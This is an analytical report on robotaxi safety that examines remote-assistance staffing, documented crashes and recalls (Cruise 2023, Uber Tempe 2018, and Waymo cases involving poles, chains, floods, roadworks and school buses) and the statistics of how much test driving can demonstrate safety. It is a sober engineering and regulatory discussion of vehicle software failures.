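The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. It concedes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where the car does its own braking and steering. Waymo's staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer, so the network causes only a small part of the delay. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer, and a latency of 250 milliseconds in each direction accounts for 7 of those metres.

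The delay is much longer if no one is free to answer. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half of its remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office criticises. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its vehicles drive, and reserves the most complex tasks for a team in the United States.

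Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles sends one request an hour, at random times, and a person takes 30 seconds to answer each one. About 50 requests arrive per minute, and 70 people can answer 140 per minute, so hardly anyone waits. But if 700 cars in one city send a request in the same minute, the last car waits five minutes, even if no other city needs help. A staffing ratio that works for unrelated problems can fail when the problems have a common cause, just as two sensors can fail together in heavy spray.

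Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when staff are overloaded. That helps when demand rises gradually, but it doesn't help the passengers in cars that are already waiting, or the traffic around them. The companies also program their vehicles to reach a safe state on their own if the connection fails. Aurora, for example, requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody responds, which might mean pulling off the motorway.

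### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The robotaxi had correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave its lane in time. But Koopman criticises it for accelerating from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still there, because this left less time to react to a surprise. Once she had stopped, the software's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. The software checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi moved slightly to the right in its lane, possibly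 to leave her more room, and continued to speed up.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking. A camera on the robotaxi recorded the impact, but the robotaxi didn't slow down, and its software soon tracked her only intermittently. The Nissan threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second collision. If the robotaxi had braked at that instant, it would have narrowly avoided her. It sent its brake command half a second later, after detecting an unidentified object, and struck her at 30 km/h. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. That comparison is fair for the last second, but Koopman argues that the danger was visible earlier, when the robotaxi could still have slowed down as a precaution.

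The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. Its software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but to pull over after a side collision. It located the impact using tracking data from just before the collision, when the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi drove off again with the woman underneath.

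The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction, and the car entered a degraded state. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

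Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over without waiting for their advice. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a functional insufficiency. It also found that failing to classify her consistently as a pedestrian did not affect the car's response after the collision, because the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. In this case, the car had to locate the unknown object as well as detect it.

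Cruise had intended the manoeuvre to limit danger and disruption after a collision, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. NHTSA records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged the company to clear the lane quickly. He recommends that a vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under the car.

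Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its representatives didn't mention it to NHTSA or the California Department of Motor Vehicles. They relied on a video to show it, but poor internet connections probably disrupted the video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and much of the technical report is blacked out, so Koopman advises readers to assume that the published account is as favourable to the company as possible.

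### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this before it moved, a precaution Waymo had introduced early in its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a surge of these requests. The staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic by hand.

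Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Staff may then have to move the blocking car first, because advice to the car behind it is useless until the road is clear. This is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each request separately. As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, instructed the cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves.

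Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long, so the figure can't be turned into a failure rate. Even if only 1% of those crossings had involved a long wait, cars would have blocked about 70 lanes.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. This helps because a signal can look dark when it is working. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and the cameras fail to see the light of one working signal in 10,000. A signal that looks dark is then about as likely to be working as not, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. In a district where half the signals have lost power, the odds that it really is dark are 10,000 to 1. The car no longer needs to ask, though it still has to cross safely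 among confused drivers. But this solution only works for power cuts. An earthquake or a failure of the mobile network could also leave hundreds of cars in need of help, and might cut their connection to the staff.

The Cruise car should have waited for a person before it moved, whereas many of the Waymo cars would have done better to move without waiting. A developer can't fix both problems with a general rule to be more cautious or more decisive. Waiting after a collision rarely causes a queue for remote help, because few cars in a fleet collide at the same moment. Waiting at a dark traffic signal is also harmless when one car does it, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a city.

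### What an authority can check

A developer may argue that nobody needs to list every rare hazard, because the car will stop whenever it doesn't understand a situation. This approach helps with certification because engineers can study how the car stops, even though they can't describe an unknown hazard. The argument holds only if the car notices that something is wrong, stops somewhere safe, and doesn't need help at the same time as too many other cars.

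Testers can list many of the places where a car should not stop, such as railway crossings, tunnels, fire station exits and fast lanes at night, and check whether the car gets clear of each before it stops. They can also put a dummy under a car after a staged collision and check that the car stays still. It is much harder to test whether the car notices a problem that nobody has thought of.

A developer can test the capacity of its remote assistance in simulation by having every car in a city request help within a few minutes, or by cutting the connection. The authority would then look at how many cars block a lane, for how long, and whether an ambulance could get past. In 2025, Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether staff only advised the cars, but good procedures don't guarantee enough staff for a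 power cut.

An authority would also need the figures that the companies withheld from Senator Edward J. Markey as confidential. The companies could give the authority these figures without publishing them. His office has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency and reporting. The reporting rules could be the most useful part if they cover the number of requests and the longest waits at busy times. A limit on latency would not have prevented the queue in San Francisco, because the cars were waiting for people to become available.

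## What do the recorded failures show?

Investigators and manufacturers have described some real failures in enough detail to show which part of the driving system went wrong. The fullest account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents and issues recommendations. Most of the others are recall reports, in which a manufacturer tells NHTSA about a safety defect and its response. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had usually updated the software or restricted where the cars could drive before filing the report.

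### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching in automated mode with a safety driver on board. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. At 63 km/h, the speed at impact, a car travels about 98 metres in that time. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the ladder, the car could have stopped in 34 metres.

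The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, each change of label reset the tracking. A tracker calculates velocity from successive positions. For a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, two positions a second apart are enough to predict that the person will cross a lane within about three seconds. After a reset, the software has only one position and can't calculate velocity, so it has to assume that the object will move as things with the new label usually do. The NTSB found that the system tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

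About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to swerve around the pedestrian as if she were standing still. It dropped this plan when lidar data showed a moving bicycle. At 1.2 seconds it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash. Uber left that to the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene. Under the same assumptions as before, emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 45 km/h.

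Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. It was foreseeable that people might cross there. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing, which suggests that some did. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber changed its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is Uber's own claim about a crash whose details its engineers already knew.

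### A pickup, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's steered wheels, now at the rear, were turned to one side, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind, mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

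Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company described such encounters as "exceptionally rare". They probably are, but their rarity has no bearing on what happens when a fleet meets one. Two human drivers might both have misjudged the pickup, but cars with the same software are much more likely to fail in the same way. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 cars by 12 January.

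The next recall followed a crash in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. A Waymo car was pulling over to collect a passenger at 8 mph (13 km/h), a speed given in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
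- Perception had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away.

A damage score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs an estimate like this so that it doesn't brake for plastic bags, but a pole should score high.

The four conditions weren't independent. If they had been, and each had held for one pole in 20, all four would have held for one in 160,000. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* describes an alley lined with poles at street level, inside the yellow lines. Without a hard edge on the map, the strip where the poles stood looked like a good place to pull over, as Koopman points out in Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024). He guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without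 trouble. He also asks how the low damage score got through peer review, simulation and road tests, which the recall report doesn't explain. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in all 672 cars within about two weeks.

Waymo took much longer to address collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo then reported nine more. NHTSA said some of the cases involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo replied that it had already identified the problem and was working on it. It finished installing improved software in December 2024, two years after the earliest of these collisions, and recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025.

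NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the 16 collisions to how the system detected or responded to the object, so an outsider can't tell whether the lidar missed a thin chain or the planner failed to respond to it. Waymo says that the new software version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last collision happened on 11 December 2024, when part of the fleet already had the new version, but the report doesn't specify which version that car was running.

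### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected the water and classified it as potentially impassable, but still drove in at a reduced speed.

The system already had the information it needed, so better sensors might not have helped. The software slowed the vehicle when it should have stopped. That may have been because most water on a road is shallow and a car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) doesn't explain the choice. It covers 3,791 vehicles with two generations of Waymo's system, some of which had been in service since 2022.

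The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. A spokesperson quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* called such roads "an area of improvement". In May 2026 the company was still developing the final remedy. The interim remedy narrows the ODD but doesn't change how the cars respond to water, so it works only where Waymo can predict the flood and would not keep cars away from a burst water main on a dry day.

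Roadworks led to a similar recall two months later. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

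Waymo again stopped most or all of its freeway driving, updated the software in June and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because cars had entered closed sections. It doesn't give the dates when the cars entered them, so it doesn't establish that the June update failed.

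### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car that had stopped beside such a bus and then turned left around its front. The car passed close to children getting off on one side, then passed the stop sign on the other.

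ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying that the lights and the sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, and that the car drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children. This may well be accurate, but a human driver who saw children getting off a school bus would assume that the lights were on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered similar earlier incidents very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

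Many of the other school bus incidents had a different cause. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to make room, even though the bus was standing still to let children cross.

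NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus to 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated its software so that the cars no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

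The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. All five were in November, and some cars didn't get the update until the 17th, so old software may explain some of them. The district was not convinced by the fix and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply.

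On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin drove past a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and two stop arms out. Old software can't explain this, because the update had come almost two months earlier. The bus was on an undivided road, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth car passed while it waited. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the stop arms, followed by one more car.

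NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, and the NTSB has yet to determine the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Still, the Waymo car had acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. Nothing in the account suggests that the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. The November update could have worked as intended and still made no difference.

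On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every affected car had the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026".

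Both statements are weaker than they sound. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing mentions "a large number of reported incidents" but gives no total, and that opening a query is not a finding. The period after the fix may also be much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025 and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7, so the fix would have helped a good deal without solving the problem.

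A car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation. The 22 September case, which Waymo counts as the first, led to none. Schools also close for the summer, so there are fewer chances to be cited then.

Self-driving vehicles have passed stopped school buses for at least three apparent reasons: signals hidden from view, a faulty judgement about blocking the bus, and a wrong answer from a remote worker. Koopman's heavy-tail calculation assumes that each fix removes one entire kind of surprise, but a fix for the school bus failures removed only part of the problem.

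### Which part failed

The table sorts the cases by where the trouble seems to have started.

| Case | Where it started | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Classification: the label kept changing | No correct prediction, and no emergency braking by design |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Prediction: wrong path for a vehicle at an angle | Two collisions |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Classification: low damage score | The car pulled over into the pole |
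| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Detection or response | 16 collisions |
| School bus in Atlanta, 2025 | Detection of the signals, and the meaning of the scene | The car drove around the bus |
| School buses in the 2025 recall | Prediction: the car seemed to be blocking the bus | The car moved off |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Classification: doubt about the signals | A wrong answer, which the car accepted |
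| Flooded road, 2026 | Response | The car slowed but drove in |
| Freeway roadworks, 2026 | Recognition of closures, and response | Cars entered closed lanes |

The Cruise collision would count as a failure of both detection and response, because the software misjudged where the woman was and then pulled the car over. The cars that blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut mostly had trouble with response.

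Missed objects explain fewer of these failures than the ladder example might suggest. The Uber car detected the pedestrian, and the Waymo cars detected the flood water and stopped for many of the buses. Better novelty detection might have helped with a chain or the towed pickup, but not with a car that correctly identified a school bus and then drove away. A simple check that blocks any path through a solid object would probably have prevented the collisions with the pole and the pickup, but it would not have kept a car out of the water or behind the stop arm.

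In the school-bus and roadworks recalls, the software also had to choose between two sensible aims. Keeping out of a bus's way is reasonable, and so is avoiding other hazards on a freeway, but the software prioritized its aims in the wrong order. A developer can test each rule separately and find nothing wrong, because the failure appears only when the two rules conflict.

This sorting depends heavily on Waymo's own words. In all six of its recall reports, the field for the cause of the defect is empty or marked "not reported". The school-bus report explains the cause in some detail elsewhere, but the report on gates and chains hardly explains it.

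### Familiar hazards

Of these cases, only the towed pickup comes close to something nobody would have thought to list. Even there, only the persistent angle was odd, because vehicles travel backwards behind tow trucks every day. The pole crash needed an unusual coincidence of ordinary things. The other cases involved things a learner driver would be familiar with: people crossing roads where they shouldn't, chains on driveways, flooding rivers, and school buses making stops.

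So the heavy tail must include some situations that people can imagine. When Waymo released its August 2025 software, a stopped school bus became what ISO 21448 calls an unknown hazardous scenario, a danger that the developers had not identified. Waymo's developers knew about school buses, but they apparently didn't know that a change in the prediction software would make cars drive past stopped ones.

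An approval authority can easily ask for a test with a school bus, but it would have to repeat the test after every major release, since a car that passed in July 2025 might have failed in September. It would also need many versions of the test, including some with the bus at different angles or on the far side of the road, and some in which a remote worker gives the car the wrong answer.

Recall files may be a biased sample of failures, because NHTSA looks for patterns and one-off events rarely form one. The pickup might have attracted less attention if only one car had hit it. The files prove that familiar hazards cause many failures, but they don't refute the original claim, because they could be missing many failures caused by unimaginable hazards.

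NHTSA is also investigating a case that resembles the ball in the residential street. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo car, suffering minor injuries. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. All of these were reasons to expect a child in the road. It is not yet settled whether the car should have been going more slowly.

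### Events that nobody counted

NHTSA's 2024 investigation of Waymo began with 22 reports and soon added nine more. By the time it closed in July 2025, it had 367, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Some of the added reports came from another year of driving by a growing fleet, but some probably came in because NHTSA asked for them. Anyone who judged the problem by the first 22 reports would have badly underestimated the number of events.

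Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate without the number of encounters. Waymo's cars hit gates and chains at least 16 times. Sixteen collisions would be a terrible rate, 1.6%, if the cars had met 1,000 gates and chains in their path, but only 0.0016% if they had met a million. The recall report doesn't give the number of encounters, and Waymo might have trouble working it out, since a chain that the software never detected may not appear in its logs as a chain.

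Events without a collision are even easier to miss. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, but NHTSA learned from other sources about some Waymo cars that drove on the wrong side of the road without hitting anything. A car that makes it through flood water may leave no public record. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Without such cameras, a school district may never learn of an illegal pass, so the higher count in Austin, 19 incidents compared with six recorded in Atlanta, doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there.

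The company often knows more about failures than the regulator does. Waymo found the school-bus case of 22 September by monitoring its fleet, three days before the first related citation. A regulator that relied on crashes and citations would have had no record of it.

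## How much driving would prove that rare hazards are handled?

Driving a long way without a serious crash is some evidence that a fleet can handle rare hazards, including ones nobody has listed. The strength of this evidence depends on the distance and on whether the cars will keep the same software and stay on the same roads.

### 275 million miles without a death

Suppose a car has fatal crashes independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. The number of fatal crashes in d miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none at all is

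P(0) = e^(−r·d).

A tester who wants a car with this rate to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time sets the probability to 0.05 and solves for the distance:

d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r.

For r, the tester can use a regulator's limit, such as the European Union's, or the record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. Existing fleets would have needed decades or even centuries to complete such tests, so the study concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

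Tests that count more common events need much less driving. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, replied on a mailing list that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's rates for human drivers as 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At these rates, the formula gives 1.6 million miles for crashes and 3.9 million for injuries.

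Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal and will still do so in driverless cars. That is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but rare hazards may cause unusually severe ones. A seat belt doesn't help a pedestrian under the car, and it may not save a passenger in deep water.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test at 95% confidence only limits how often an unacceptable car would pass by luck. Passing doesn't mean that a car has a 95% chance of being safe.

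A car that is safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. The tester could instead allow one death over 435 million miles, but has to choose this before the test begins. If the tester plans for 275 million miles and extends the test to 435 million only after a death, the chance that a car exactly at the limit passes rises from 5% to 7.6%.

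### Why an improvement takes billions of miles

So far the test only asks whether the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is somewhat safer takes far longer. Suppose a car's true death rate, r_c, is 20% below the human rate, r_h. The number of deaths varies randomly by about its square root, so the difference has to be large compared with that variation:

(r_h − r_c) · d ≥ 1.645 · √(r_c · d), and therefore d ≥ 1.645² · r_c / (r_h − r_c)².

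The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers and 0.872 for the car, the required distance is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43, which is just enough of a difference to tell them apart. (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the distance as 500 billion miles, which is probably a slip for 5 billion.) Even over 5 billion miles, a car that really is 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing would require 11 billion miles.

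The formula divides by the square of the difference in rates, so proving a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. For a car that is 5% safer, it gives 94 billion.

An authority may want a stricter limit for rare hazards than the human average. To show that deaths from unlisted hazards alone stay below a tenth of the human rate, it would need 2.75 billion miles of driving without such a death.

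### A new release restarts the count

The formula assumes that the car's failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after an August 2025 software release, according to the recall report, and the miles driven before that release did not reveal the problem.

From April through June 2026, Waymo added 50.7 million driverless miles to its published total. At that pace, it would have to run one version of its driving system for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. A version used for only a month would drive about 17 million. Even if nobody died in those miles, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 17.6 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

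When most of the software is unchanged, most of the old evidence often carries over, but no one can say how much. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly.

Waymo combines all versions of its driving system in its safety statistics, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. It compares this with studies of emergency braking that combine several manufacturers' systems. The combined statistics measure how safe the fleet has been so far. Waymo relies instead on its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

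### How much can prior belief save?

Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results, but normally they have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could justify all those probabilities, and optimistic ones can make a dangerous car look safe.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference as a safer way to do this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The engineers state only a partial belief, such as being θ = 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than an ambitious design goal, ε. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

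For a test without a death, the least favourable distribution places the 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the other 10% just above the limit r, where the car is too dangerous but has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After d miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θ · e^(−ε·d) / [θ · e^(−ε·d) + (1 − θ) · e^(−r·d)].

Suppose r is the human death rate and ε is a tenth of it. With θ = 90%, the confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles, 72% less than RAND's 275 million. With θ = 80% it takes 159 million miles, and with θ = 50% it takes 300 million, so a weak belief doesn't reduce the mileage below RAND's figure. With θ = 95%, the developer doesn't need to drive at all, because it was 95% confident at the start.

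If someone does die, the engineers must also state the lowest death rate they consider possible. Otherwise the least favourable distribution would place all the favourable belief on a death rate of zero, which a single death rules out.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) finds that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if the design allows strong expectations of safety before road tests. This condition is hard to meet for unknown hazards. Track tests and design reviews can support a strong belief that the vehicle handles ladders and school buses, but the 90% must also cover situations that nobody has thought of.

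Betschinske and colleagues add that there is no standard way to turn expert knowledge into a prior distribution. The choice of prior affects the required distance even when no expert knowledge is assumed. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives the same 275 million miles as before. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also generally regard as uninformative, puts more weight on rates near zero and reduces the distance to 176 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted standard.

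### Making the test affordable

In work funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes when it doesn't need to. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, suggests comparing the rate of needless braking with the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. It uses the formula derived above to calculate the test distance.

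This comparison is stricter than it needs to be, because most needless braking harms nobody. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one serious injury from needless braking per 100 million miles. Suppose also that another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 20% of those, and half of the collisions cause a serious injury. Then 1% of needless braking events (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) cause a serious injury. Needless braking may therefore occur once per million miles, and 3 million miles without needless braking are enough instead of 300 million. This reduction is valid if the three percentages are correct, but they may depend on the system, since a car that drives differently also gets into different situations.

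Another approach is to separate how often a hazard appears from how often the car fails when it does:

failures per mile = hazards per mile × probability of failure per hazard.

If low objects such as ladders appear in the lane once per 100,000 miles, a car that misses one in 1,000 of them fails once per 100 million miles. To show that a car misses no more than one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Those encounters would take 300 million miles of road driving, but the developer can stage them as 3,000 trials on a test track. The developer must still show that the objects on the track resemble those on the road, and the method works only for hazards that somebody has listed.

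Sequential testing lets the tester check the results continuously and continue after a failure without restarting. It saves little driving if there are no failures. At 99% confidence, it can require less driving than the ordinary test only if the tester accepts that about 92% of good systems will fail the test.

The other approaches include choosing difficult routes, replacing some of the driving with simulation, and relying on redundant sensors, which works only if the sensors don't share weaknesses. Betschinske and colleagues found substantial gaps or weaknesses in every approach, and none that could fully replace test driving. They also quote a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, under which Level 3 systems need "a similar amount of real-world test driving" as current Level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but it isn't based on the usual statistical calculation, which would give a distance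 too long to drive for the higher levels.

### How many kinds of surprise are still unseen?

Testers can also use the surprises they have already logged to estimate how often new kinds will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a fleet logs 400 surprises in 10,000 hours, and 300 of them are of a kind that appears only once. If a surprise chosen at random from the log had come last, it would have been new to the testers only if no other surprise in the log was of the same kind. That is true of 300 of the 400, so about three quarters of the next surprises should be of kinds the testers haven't seen.

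The hourly rate follows from the Poisson model. Let λ_i be the hourly rate of kind i. The probability that this kind has not appeared after t hours is e^(−λ_i·t), so the total rate of the unseen kinds is

Σ λ_i · e^(−λ_i·t).

The expected number of kinds that have appeared exactly once is Σ λ_i · t · e^(−λ_i·t), which is the same sum multiplied by t. The testers can therefore estimate the rate of unseen kinds without knowing what they are, by dividing the number of kinds seen once, n₁, by the time:

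n₁ / t = 300 / 10,000 = 0.03 per hour.

Random variation could shift this by about 0.004 in either direction.

The fleet met 0.04 surprises an hour. If the developer permanently fixed every kind of surprise in the log, 0.03 an hour would remain, and the car would still meet one every 33 hours instead of every 25. If only four of the 400 surprises had been of a kind seen once, the same work would have removed 99% of surprises. An authority could use this estimate to check how heavy the tail is for a particular fleet.

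The estimate covers only the surprises that somebody noticed. It also depends on what counts as a kind, since an annotator who separates aluminium ladders from wooden ones will find more kinds that appear only once. The 0.03 figure is a rate of surprises, not of injuries. If one new surprise in 1,000 leads to a crash, such a crash happens about every 33,000 hours.

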